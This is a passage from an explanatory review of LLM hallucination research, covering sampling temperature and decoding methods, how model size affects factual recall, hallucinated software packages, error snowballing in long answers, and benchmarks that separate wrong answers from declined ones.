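Larger models made fewer entity errors with both greedy decoding and nucleus sampling, but nucleus sampling raised the error rate by 12 to 15 percentage points at every size. The model with 8.3 billion parameters made fewer errors with greedy decoding than the one with 530 billion did with nucleus sampling. False prompts led to more errors than true ones, and the gap grew from 4 percentage points in the smallest model to 7 in the largest. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at imitating the prompt.

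Greedy decoding often produces text that repeats itself. After the sentence about shortness of breath, the largest model repeated an American Cancer Society estimate of new cases until it reached the length limit. Nucleus sampling almost never caused such loops.

### Less randomness towards the end of a sentence

"Samuel Witwer's father is" can still become a true sentence, but "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister" is false. Lee and colleagues therefore reasoned that randomness does more harm late in a sentence, when fewer continuations are true. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, lowers p as a sentence proceeds. For the token at position t,

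pₜ = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

where λ sets how fast p falls and ω is the lowest value it can reach. At the start of each sentence, p returns to its original value. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the first three tokens have values of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, and the lower limit applies from the twelfth token on.

For the model with 1.3 billion parameters, these settings reduced the entity error from 52.4% to 42.1%, close to the 39.9% of greedy decoding. Repetition was 7.1%, compared with 33.1% for greedy decoding. Diversity, measured as the share of four-word sequences that were distinct across ten continuations of the same prompt, fell from 0.88 to 0.55. Greedy decoding produces the same text ten times, so it could hardly score above 0.1, and it scored 0.05. Ordinary nucleus sampling at lower values of p is a fairer comparison, and the new method made fewer errors than it did at the same level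 of diversity.

Changing the training method made a bigger difference than changing the decoding method. Training the same model on more Wikipedia text barely changed its errors. But when the researchers put the article's title before every sentence and trained the model only on the second half of each sentence, the entity error fell from 42.1% to 23.6% with the same sampling settings. Many of the errors therefore came from what the model had learned.

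### Errors that remain at low temperature

With greedy decoding, the largest model still had an entity error of 20.9%. Some of its errors were mix-ups, such as naming Gayle Forman as the author of *The Best of Me* instead of Nicholas Sparks, another American novelist with similar books. The sentence about Witwer's father also came from greedy decoding and was apparently entirely invented.

*HACK* (2025) found that models can hallucinate with certainty, which it measured by how little the meaning varied across repeated answers. A model can therefore give the same wrong answer consistently. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 made more of the hallucinations in Mistral models count as certain. This increase is partly built into the measure, because a lower temperature makes repeated answers more alike.

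Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) go further in *Hallucinations in LLMs* and blame low temperature for hallucination. They argue that always favouring likely tokens can lock in an early mistake. For example, a model that wrongly calls a lawyer a doctor may build the rest of the biography on that error. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, take the more usual view that raising the temperature makes text less repetitive but also less accurate.

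The argument about early mistakes is weak because a sampled mistake also becomes part of the text that the model continues. If the model is calibrated, the most likely token is right at least as often as a sampled one. Greedy decoding is then right with probability equal to the largest pᵢ. Sampling at a temperature of 1 is right with probability Σpᵢ², because the program draws token i with probability pᵢ and that token is right with probability pᵢ. This sum can't exceed the largest pᵢ. In the example where no year has a high probability, greedy decoding is right 30% of the time and sampling is right 25.6% of the time. Lamba and colleagues' claim holds where the model gives a wrong answer the highest probability, as in the last three rows of the temperature table.

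Variety among sampled drafts can make longer answers more accurate, because the most likely text doesn't always express the most likely claim. Suppose a model gives one wording of a wrong answer a probability of 0.4, and three wordings of the right answer 0.2 each. The most likely text is wrong, but the right answer has a total probability of 0.6. A program can find the right answer by sampling many drafts and keeping the one that agrees best with the rest. Cheng, Liang and colleagues describe this approach as remarkably effective for factual accuracy, and developed a version for open-ended text.

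Recent tests have found that temperature makes little difference. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 in four open models on 1,094 questions, with everything else fixed. The share of questions with complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. *HalluHard* (2026), which tests models in multi-turn conversations, also found that temperature had a negligible effect on hallucination. Users of some leading models can't easily change the temperature. The GPT models in that test had no temperature setting, and Google advised leaving Gemini 3 at 1.0 because lower values could cause loops or worse reasoning.

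*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models on questions about supplied documents and concluded that a temperature of zero can increase hallucination in most models, which seems to support Lamba and colleagues. But this conclusion comes from counting which of four temperatures did best, and three of them (0.4, 0.7 and 1.0) were above zero. If temperature had no effect, one of those three would still do best about three-quarters of the time. For overall accuracy, zero was best in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. The differences were modest, and with the longest documents they were mostly under two percentage points.

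### Why temperature matters less now

One reason may be that chat models' probabilities are already sharp. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters prefer typical text, and that training on their ratings concentrates a model's output on it. They looked at 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompts that raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters tended to consider the more typical answer more helpful. If α is the strength of this preference, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model, then among equally good responses

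p(after training) ∝ p(base model)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

This has the same form as the temperature formula, with T = 1/γ. If α and β are equal, training has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5, except that it acts on whole responses rather than single tokens. This sharpening makes a model more accurate only where the base model already favoured the right answer, and it can strengthen confident errors.

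The effect of sampling may also shrink as models get larger. In *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, Yang, Si and Lin (2025) had three Qwen 2.5 chat models reply to FaithDial conversations using a supplied passage. For the model with 3 billion parameters, a trained judge rated 90.5% of greedy replies as faithful, but only 85.4% of top-k replies. The gap was 2.5 points at 7 billion parameters and 0.3 points at 14 billion. Lee and colleagues did not see the gap shrink with size, but they tested base models without a source passage.

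### Variety of wording, answers and claims

Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that whether variation in a model's output is good or bad depends on the task. Different wordings of the same fact do no harm. Different answers are useful when someone asks for story ideas, or when a question is ambiguous, such as "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?", where both Joe Biden and Donald Trump are right. But when a question has one right answer, different factual claims can't all be true, so variety conflicts with accuracy. A single reply may need both variety and consistency. For a question about chronic pain, Dhingra wants a wide range of treatments but consistent facts about each drug.

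Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, put numbers on the distinction. They define validity as the total probability that a model gives to valid outputs, and diversity as

diversity = e^H / |V|

where |V| is the number of valid outputs and H is the entropy, or spread, of the model's probabilities over them. If a model names California half the time and Texas the other half when asked for a random US state, its validity is perfect. But e^H is 2, so its diversity is 2/50, or 0.04. Someone's date of birth has only one valid value, so diversity is always 1 and sampling can't add anything valid.

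Even where many answers are valid, raising the temperature is a poor way to reach them. Much of the probability taken from the most likely answers goes to a long tail of mostly invalid tokens, which are individually unlikely but very numerous. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also prove that the problem grows with length. If probabilities fall geometrically with rank and nearly all outputs must be valid, adjusting temperature alone can't stop diversity from falling by roughly half or more with each open choice, which leaves less than a thousandth of it after ten choices.

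Sampling for variety can produce invalid answers even when the model ranks every valid token above the invalid ones. Llama 3.1 8B did this when naming random states, but ordinary sampling settings couldn't cut the list in the right place. When the researchers gave the sampling program only the number of valid tokens at each step, it kept that many of the top tokens and achieved perfect validity and diversity. In story writing, valid and invalid tokens were mixed throughout the ranking, so no cutoff worked well, and larger models were only slightly better. A judge model counted story text as valid if it was grammatical and sensible, so those results don't measure whether the stories were true.

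### Newer ways to get variety

In Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, only the prompt changes. The user asks for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, and a probability for each. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time. When prompted directly for US states, models kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave were close to how often each state appears in a large body of web text.

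Zhang and colleagues report no loss of factual accuracy, but they checked this with commonsense reasoning questions, which are a limited test of whether a model invents details. Asking for probabilities may also be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for all the answers without probabilities. When models could list up to 100 answers to simple questions, adding probabilities changed the share of valid answers they found from 92.4% to 93.8% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o.

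Training can also increase variety. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, rewarded models for writing sets of stories that differed in genre, style, tone and names. Diversity was more than 9% higher on average than with other methods, and quality held up. Invented characters aren't false claims, so this kind of variety doesn't reduce accuracy.

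Collaborative decoding, by Yang and colleagues, is for replies based on a supplied passage. At each step the model predicts the next token twice, with the passage and without it. The program blends the two predictions, relying more on the passage when they disagree or when the model is unsure without it. It then favours tokens that relate closely to the passage and takes the highest-scoring one, so there is no random draw. On FaithDial, with a Llama 2 chat model of 7 billion parameters, the results were:

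| Decoding method | Replies judged faithful | Diversity of wording | Use of the passage without copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 86.9% | 31.4 | 30.0 |
| Top-k | 75.3% | 36.2 | 34.5 |
| Nucleus | 79.7% | 35.6 | 34.3 |
| Factual-nucleus | 82.0% | 34.1 | 32.9 |
| Collaborative | 90.8% | 35.6 | 29.9 |

Yang and colleagues' method produced replies as varied in wording as those from nucleus sampling and more faithful than those from greedy decoding, though they copied from the passage about as much as greedy replies did. Faithfulness rose by only 0.7 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The method also needs a source, so it doesn't help with questions asked without one.

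The method in *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) keeps only tokens whose probability is at least Σpᵢ², the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. With this method, Mistral 7B solved an average of 56.2% of school mathematics problems across temperatures from 0.5 to 2, compared with 43.8% with nucleus sampling. Llama 3 70B solved 93.2% and 87.0%, respectively. The advantage came mostly from high temperatures, at which the method limits how much the text can vary. On science questions, its diversity score was 0.63 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.64 at 2, while nucleus sampling's score rose from 0.63 to 1.00 and its accuracy fell sharply. Tan and colleagues tested reasoning and story writing but did not test hallucination.

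The Ebola example suggests that, for factual questions, the cutoff removes every wrong answer only if the model has learned the right one. At a temperature of 1, the cutoff is 0.81 for the model that has learned the right year, so only 2019 remains. For the model that hasn't learned the year, the cutoff is 0.26, which leaves 2020 and 2019, and the answer is wrong 53% of the time. For the model that has learned a wrong year, the cutoff is 0.54, so only 2021 remains and the answer is always wrong.

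## Do larger pretrained models hallucinate less, and why?

Larger models learn more facts, and no sampling setting can supply a fact that a model never learned. Lee and colleagues' largest base model made about half as many entity errors as their smallest. On TruthfulQA, however, larger models at first did worse, because they were better at repeating popular misconceptions. The effect of size therefore depends partly on which errors are counted.

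Hron, Culp and colleagues studied the simplest case, errors about facts that a model has definitely read, in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024). They trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch on a Google knowledge graph, where each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "track" and a song title. In the test, a model received the subject and relation and had to supply the object. Any object that the training set didn't pair with them counted as a hallucination.

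On a fixed set of facts, larger models and models trained for longer hallucinated less. But each fact appeared only once per pass through the data, so the models needed at least 20 passes to approach their lowest error rate. After learning from about 6.5 million facts, the largest, longest-trained model still gave wrong answers for about 5% of them. Even that error rate required a model about ten times as large as recommended by a standard rule for balancing model size against training text. At a temperature of zero, the error rate fell to about 1.5%, but the model then gave fewer of the right answers where several existed, as when a paper has more than one author.

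At any given model size, a training set ten times as large led to more hallucination because the same weights had to store more facts. On facts missing from the training set, no model's error rate fell below 50%, and training for more than about 20 passes raised that rate. This agrees with Kalai and Vempala's argument about facts that follow no pattern. A larger model can retain more of its training data, but the extra size doesn't help it produce the correct song names for an album missing from that data.

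### Recall across 38 models

Smith and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds for models trained on ordinary text. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "energy", with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. The models produced 8,913 references. SourceVerify, an automated service, searched for each one and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the records it found.

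A matching detail raised a reference's score and a contradicted one lowered it. Suppose the title, authors and year match, the venue is wrong, and the model gave no identifier. The weights for these fields are 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15, so the score is

(0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.60

Smith and colleagues multiplied this by a score for relevance to the topic and called the result "quality". Quality therefore measures accurate recall, and one minus quality is not a hallucination rate.

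For the main analysis they used 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The best-fitting curve was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a topic with 1.2 million works, the sum in brackets is 1.34 + 2.80 − 5.19 = −1.05, and σ(−1.05) is 0.26. The curve gives these values for three of the topics:

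| Topic | Works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.2 million | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Voter turnout | 10,283 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

By this formula, making a model ten times as large helps as much as making a topic about 1,600 times as common. This comparison exaggerates the importance of size relative to training text, because extra papers on a topic mostly add new facts rather than repeat existing ones.

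Size and topic frequency together accounted for 60% of the variation in quality across the 16 models, and size alone accounted for 42%. Much of the rest came from differences between models of the same size. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had an average quality of 0.32, while Qwen3 8B without reasoning had 0.05.

The smallest models recalled few real references. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, and the service could verify only 22. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in every topic. Larger models repeated themselves in these ways less often and produced real references more often. The service fully verified 30% of references from Llama 3.1 8B and 72% from the 405-billion-parameter base model, while the share it couldn't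 verify at all fell from 42% to 13%. Many of the remaining references were to real papers but had wrong details.

The grading seems sound. Human reviewers agreed with the service on 94.4% of ratings, and every disagreement concerned a real reference that the service had failed to confirm. The lead author co-founded SourceVerify, but the other four authors did this check. The prompt matters more for interpreting the results, because it required ten references and no commentary, which left a model little opportunity to indicate that it could recall only three. The test therefore shows how much a model can recall, but not how often it would invent a reference if it could list fewer.

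The study is also correlational, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. Larger models often have better training data too, and for most of these models, nobody outside the companies can see how often each topic appears in the training data. The experiments by Hron and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues are better evidence that size itself matters, because they varied model size while controlling which facts the models were trained on, though their models were far smaller.

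### Capacity, interference and the long tail

The simplest explanation is that larger models can store more facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) applies Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate that models can store about two bits per parameter to arbitrary facts, such as the year a university opened. If the year could be any of about 500, it takes about nine bits to specify, since 2⁹ is 512. At two bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could store at most about 220 million such years, even if it stored nothing else. Better training can help a model reason with fewer parameters, but the model can't deduce a founding year it hasn't stored.

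Li tested this with about 1,300 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Many of these models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights to process each token. Their accuracy depended more on the total number of weights than on the number used per token, as one would expect if the facts are spread over all the weights.

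Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual accuracy at a given size rose by about 1.6 points a year, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On reasoning tests, by contrast, small new models soon match large old ones, and Li cites an estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If factual recall improved that quickly, accuracy at a given size would rise by about 15 points a year.

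The relationship with size is probably less neat than it looks, because Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions by difficulty and dropped any question that a smaller model answered correctly but a larger one failed. This removed about 15% of the questions, including some of the evidence against the trend. A wrong answer and "I don't know" also both scored zero, so this is another test of recall, and it makes cautious models look less knowledgeable than they are.

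Smith and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on interference. A neural network represents a concept as a direction in a space with many dimensions. When it represents more concepts than the space has dimensions, the directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Retrieving one concept then also picks up a little of the others as noise.

If the directions are close to random, two of them typically overlap by about 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions. The overlap is 0.1 with 100 dimensions and 0.01 with 10,000. In this account, a model recalls a concept when

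signal from the concept > 1/√N

and the signal is stronger for concepts that come up more often in training. A rare concept with a signal of 0.05 would be lost in the noise of the smaller space but would stand out in the larger one. More text about the concept raises the left side, and a larger model lowers the right side.

The noise falls slowly as models grow. Smith and colleagues cite measurements suggesting that a model with ten times as many parameters has about 2.5 times as many dimensions at each layer. If the number of dimensions per layer is what matters, the overlap falls by only about 37%. They may underestimate the benefit of size, since a larger model usually also has more layers.

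Both explanations predict that larger models recall rarer facts, so the fitted curve isn't evidence for one over the other. Interference has the advantage of explaining why a model might store a fact but fail to recall it, as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 often did in Calderon and colleagues' tests. References with one wrong detail are consistent with both explanations, since they could come from noisy recall or from a model with limited capacity that stored a paper's title but not its venue. Smith and colleagues say only that their data are consistent with interference, and they could not measure the signal and the noise separately.

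There is direct evidence that larger models recall more obscure information, whatever the mechanism. Among the real references that models recalled in Smith and colleagues' study, the median paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base model. Across ten models, a tenfold increase in size roughly halved the median citation count. Li found that the same increase in size raised accuracy by about 7 points on the easiest questions, which most models could already answer, by 30 points at the fourth difficulty level, and by only 2 points on the hardest questions.

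Even very large models still do worse on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a quality of 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters, while the rounded coefficients in their formula give about 33 trillion. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, because both are far larger than any model they tested. Still, both are large enough that supplying a document is probably a more practical way to get rare facts right.

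### Things that don't exist

A model can recall more real facts without getting better at noticing that a name is made up. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested this in *Refusing the Impossible* with 270 programming requests that no correct program could satisfy. Some were impossible in theory, such as counting exactly the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others named something plausible that nobody had made, such as `dotenv-vault-lite`, a supposed JavaScript package. A model passed if it pointed out the problem or gave a grounded alternative.

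They tested 17 open models. The rates of hallucination were:

| Model size | Impossible in theory | Plausible but nonexistent | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The last column is a subset of the previous column. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, with 671 billion parameters, hallucinated on all 22 of those package requests. When someone asked for `dotenv-vault-lite`, an invented package, it gave installation instructions, a list of options and a security tip. An attacker could register that name and wait for people to install the package.

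The difference makes sense given what a model can learn from its training text. A theorem about memory applies to countless requests, and textbooks explain it repeatedly. But hardly any text states that a particular package doesn't exist, because there are too many possible names. To spot a fake one, a model would need to know almost every real package and be suspicious of unfamiliar names. As the theorems on breadth show, true examples alone don't reveal which other plausible strings are false. Models did much better with misspelled names of real packages, inventing something for only 14% of them, presumably because they had seen the correct spelling so often.

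Size may not explain all of the improvement in the table. The four smallest models came out in 2023 or 2024 and the five largest in 2025 or 2026, so the comparison also reflects newer training methods. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models are a better test because they were trained in much the same way and differ mainly in size. The 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter versions both hallucinated on 46% of all requests. The larger one hallucinated slightly less on theoretical impossibilities (26% compared with 30%) but no less on plausible inventions (80% compared with 79%).

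Other tests with invented subjects have also found that larger models don't consistently hallucinate less. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, models answered questions about things that the supplied documents never mentioned. Even at their best settings, Llama 3.1 models invented answers to 40.0% of these questions at 8 billion parameters, 49.5% at 70 billion and 26.5% at 405 billion. GLM 4.5 did so for only 1.2%. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models generally became better at declining questions about nonexistent concepts up to 14 billion parameters, but that the 32-billion-parameter version hallucinated much more. Llama 3 70B also did worse than smaller Llama 3 models. These reversals suggest that post-training can outweigh size when the right response is to decline.

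### Knowing the subject but missing the details

Size helps a model identify a real subject more than it helps the model get the details right. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models to write roughly 200 words on subjects picked at random from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. Each request also named three facts to include. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children.

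An automated check first compared the response with a description of the subject. If the two didn't match, it recorded an entity error, meaning that the model had written about the wrong thing or invented one. If they did match, a second check looked for the three facts. Among the questions that models attempted, the average rate of entity errors fell from 54.8% for models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to 11.9% for the larger proprietary models. Errors in the details fell by only about 25 percentage points, from roughly 52% to 27%. Developers don't publish the sizes of the proprietary models, so pairs of open models from one family give a clearer comparison:

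| Model | Entity errors | Errors in the details |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 43.6% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 10.9% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 49.6% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 22.7% | 42.4% |

The larger gpt-oss model correctly identified the subject on about 47% of all questions, compared with about 22% for the smaller one, but it was no better at spotting plausible packages that didn't exist. Increasing a model's size can therefore greatly improve its recall without improving its ability to judge unfamiliar names.

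The improvement in details is probably larger than the table shows. A model reached the second check only if it had identified the subject, so the small models' details mostly concern easy subjects. Llama 3.1 8B passed the first check on about 39% of questions and the 405-billion-parameter version on about 55%, so the larger model's details covered more obscure subjects. The error rates include missing facts as well as false statements.

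Still, a single wrong detail in an otherwise accurate biography is harder to notice than a biography of the wrong person. The share of responses with two or three wrong facts fell from 52.9% among the small models to 19.1% among the more capable ones, but 39.7% of the more capable models' responses contained exactly one wrong fact.

### More right answers without fewer wrong ones

When a model has to name an object or list ten references, more right answers mean fewer wrong ones. On other tasks, models can avoid the question, so *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) sorted answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. It tested 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models from 2020 to 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting text.

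Larger models gave more correct answers but not fewer incorrect ones, and among base models, incorrect answers became considerably more common with scale. The additional correct and incorrect answers replaced avoidant ones. In small base models, "avoidant" usually meant that the output didn't answer the question. Similarly, the smallest models tested on TruthfulQA seemed truthful partly because their answers contained so little information.

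Whether a larger model appears to hallucinate less can depend on whether errors are counted as a share of all questions or only of those the model answers. Suppose a small model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly, and leaves 50 unanswered. A larger one answers 50 correctly and 40 incorrectly, and leaves 10 unanswered. The larger model's error rate is higher across all questions (40% versus 30%) but lower across the questions it answers (about 44% versus 60%).

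| Measure | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answers as a share of all questions | 30% | 40% |
| Incorrect answers as a share of attempted answers | 60% | 44% |
| Incorrect answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 38% | 80% |

The larger model is more accurate when it answers, but its user sees more false statements in total. Zhou and colleagues emphasised the third measure, how often a model answers when it can't answer correctly. That rate rose sharply with scale.

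They separated the effect of size from that of post-training by comparing BLOOM and LLaMA base models with versions that had received further training. The further-trained versions avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers. The models improved mostly on harder questions and still got some easy ones wrong. No model had a range of difficulty in which a user could safely stop checking its answers.

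These results describe the models of that time. The study didn't cover models that use tools or reason at length before they answer, and developers have since trained some models to decline much more often. The study is still useful because it shows that knowing more facts doesn't by itself reduce the number of false statements a model makes. If larger models also attempt more questions, the extra wrong answers can cancel out the benefit of knowing more.

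### Do errors snowball faster in larger models?

In a long answer, one false statement can lead to others, because the model continues its own text, including any mistakes. Ji and colleagues listed this problem, called exposure bias, among the causes of hallucination. One possible result is snowballing, in which a model makes a false claim and then adds more false claims to fit it, including some that it could recognise as false if asked about them separately. For instance, a model that wrongly places a chemist at Oxford might then invent an Oxford supervisor.

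*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, July 2026) argued that this problem grows with model size. The main evidence comes from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, along with a few Llama 3 and OLMo 3 models. The models wrote biographies, long answers on a wide range of topics, and descriptions of things people had asked chatbots about. Claude split the responses into claims and checked each one, using web searches for the first two tasks and a fixed collection of web pages for the third.

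Chakrabarti then fitted a curve for how the chance of an unsupported claim changes from the start of a response to the end. The measure of degradation is the relative rise:

degradation = (rate at the end − rate at the start) / rate at the start

Degradation is the relative increase in the rate of unsupported claims from start to end, so a rise from 20% to 30% is a degradation of 50%. In the biographies, larger Qwen3 models had a rate of unsupported claims up to seven times lower at the start, but their degradation was up to 39 times higher.

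The 32-billion-parameter model's degradation was 39 times that of Qwen3 1.7B, but much of this difference reflects how little room the smaller model had to get worse. Qwen3 1.7B began its biographies with an unsupported rate of 90.1%. Because the rate can't exceed 100%, its relative increase could be no more than 11%, and it was 5.8%. The larger model began at 13.8%, which left room for a relative increase of more than 600%, and its increase was 229.6%.

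The long answers on varied topics are more informative, because even the smallest model had some room to get worse. The table uses the published starting rates and degradation to work out the rates at the end:

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported at the start | Unsupported at the end | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 63.0% | 71.8% | 8.8 | 14% | 0.40 |
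| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 56.9% | 18.6 | 49% | 0.75 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 49.4% | 22.9 | 87% | 1.00 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 41.7% | 20.5 | 97% | 0.98 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 34.1% | 15.4 | 82% | 0.81 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 28.1% | 17.0 | 153% | 1.14 |

Larger models have lower error rates at both the start and the end of a response. By the end, the largest model makes unsupported claims about as often as the 4-billion-parameter model does at the start. A larger model is therefore the better choice for long answers, although its later claims are less reliable than its earlier ones.

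The last column is the fairest guide to whether degradation itself gets worse. The log-odds of a rate p, ln(p/(1 − p)), have no upper limit, so a high starting rate doesn't restrict them in the same way. Suppose they rise by 1 in two models. A starting rate of 63% becomes 82%, a relative rise of about 31%, while a starting rate of 11.1% becomes 25%, a relative rise of about 128%. The second model's relative rise is about four times as large, even though the log-odds rose by the same amount in both.

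On this scale, degradation increases between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters but shows no steady trend after that. The biographies show a similar pattern, with rises of 1.78 at 4 billion parameters, about 1.1 at 8 and 14 billion, and 1.65 at 32 billion. Chakrabarti uses these slopes to show that degradation is real, since nearly all are clearly above zero. They support that conclusion well, but they don't show that reliability keeps getting worse as models grow.

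The evidence for snowballing has the same weakness. Chakrabarti compared how often an unsupported claim followed another unsupported claim with how often one followed a supported claim. The main analysis uses only responses that contained both kinds, to make topics more comparable. In the smallest Qwen3 model the rates were 80% and 74%, a ratio of 1.08. In the 8-billion-parameter model they were 50% and 29%, a ratio of 1.71. Both rates fell with size, so the larger model was less likely to follow one unsupported claim with another. The ratio rose because the rate after supported claims fell faster. The gap between the two rates was 20 or 21 percentage points in every model from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

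Errors can also cluster without causing each other. A model may have learned about a musician's albums but not the musician's early life, and then make several mistakes in a row about childhood and school. Restricting the comparison to mixed responses doesn't rule this out.

Chakrabarti tried to isolate the cause by comparing each model with a larger one, the "oracle". For each possible next token, the disagreement is

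δ = log p(model) − log p(oracle)

and its average square has two parts:

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

Suppose a model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, while the oracle gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The values of δ are −0.59 and 1.61. Their average is 0.51, whose square contributes 0.26 to the total, and their variance contributes 1.21. Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk" and argues that a model can't detect it from its own probabilities, because calculating it requires the oracle's. Both parts shrank as models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, but risk shrank more slowly, so its share of the squared disagreement rose from 31% to 49%.

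In Qwen3 models up to 8 billion parameters, the model's uncertainty about the next token jumped at the start of the first false claim, then fell halfway back within one token. Risk took about three to five tokens to fall by half. The text therefore became fluent and confident again while it still conflicted with the oracle.

This could make later errors harder to catch. Semantic entropy, a common way to detect hallucinations, measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. Its average score was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a response, even though the later claims were almost four times as numerous. Hron and colleagues had also found that larger models' hallucinations were harder to detect, but their measure tends to fall anyway when there are fewer hallucinations.

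In the last experiment, Chakrabarti changed the model's probabilities wherever it disagreed strongly with the oracle, so that risk fell but the average disagreement stayed the same. This cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35–74% in six models from three families. It is the best evidence that what a model writes early affects its later errors. But the method lowers the probability of tokens to which the oracle gives unusually low probability, so part of the improvement may come from giving the smaller model some of the oracle's knowledge rather than from stopping a chain of errors. The method also requires a stronger model running alongside the first, and Chakrabarti presents it as an upper limit on what such control could achieve.

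Nobody checked Claude's judgements by hand in these experiments, and all the texts were long factual answers in English. Performance on other kinds of tasks may not deteriorate in the same way. In *HalluHard*'s conversations, models hallucinated more in later turns when they had to cite sources but less when they wrote code, where the follow-up requests were narrower and gave them less opportunity to invent things.

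## Why do the most capable models still answer when they do not know?

Knowing more facts and noticing when a fact is missing are separate abilities. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures both with one test. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues asked leading models hard factual questions about law, health, business, software and other fields. The models had no search tools and could decline to answer. The test reports three figures:

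accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

net score = (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, not counting those it gets right. Zhou and colleagues emphasised much the same measure for older models.

### More right answers and a higher hallucination rate

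When the test came out in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4, a model from xAI, had the highest accuracy, at 39%. GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, but it also gave more than twice as many wrong answers. The table converts the published figures into answers per 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
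|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 64% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4 | 22.0 | 63.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2 | 23.8 | 72.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (newer questions) | 79 | 12 | about 57% | 67 |

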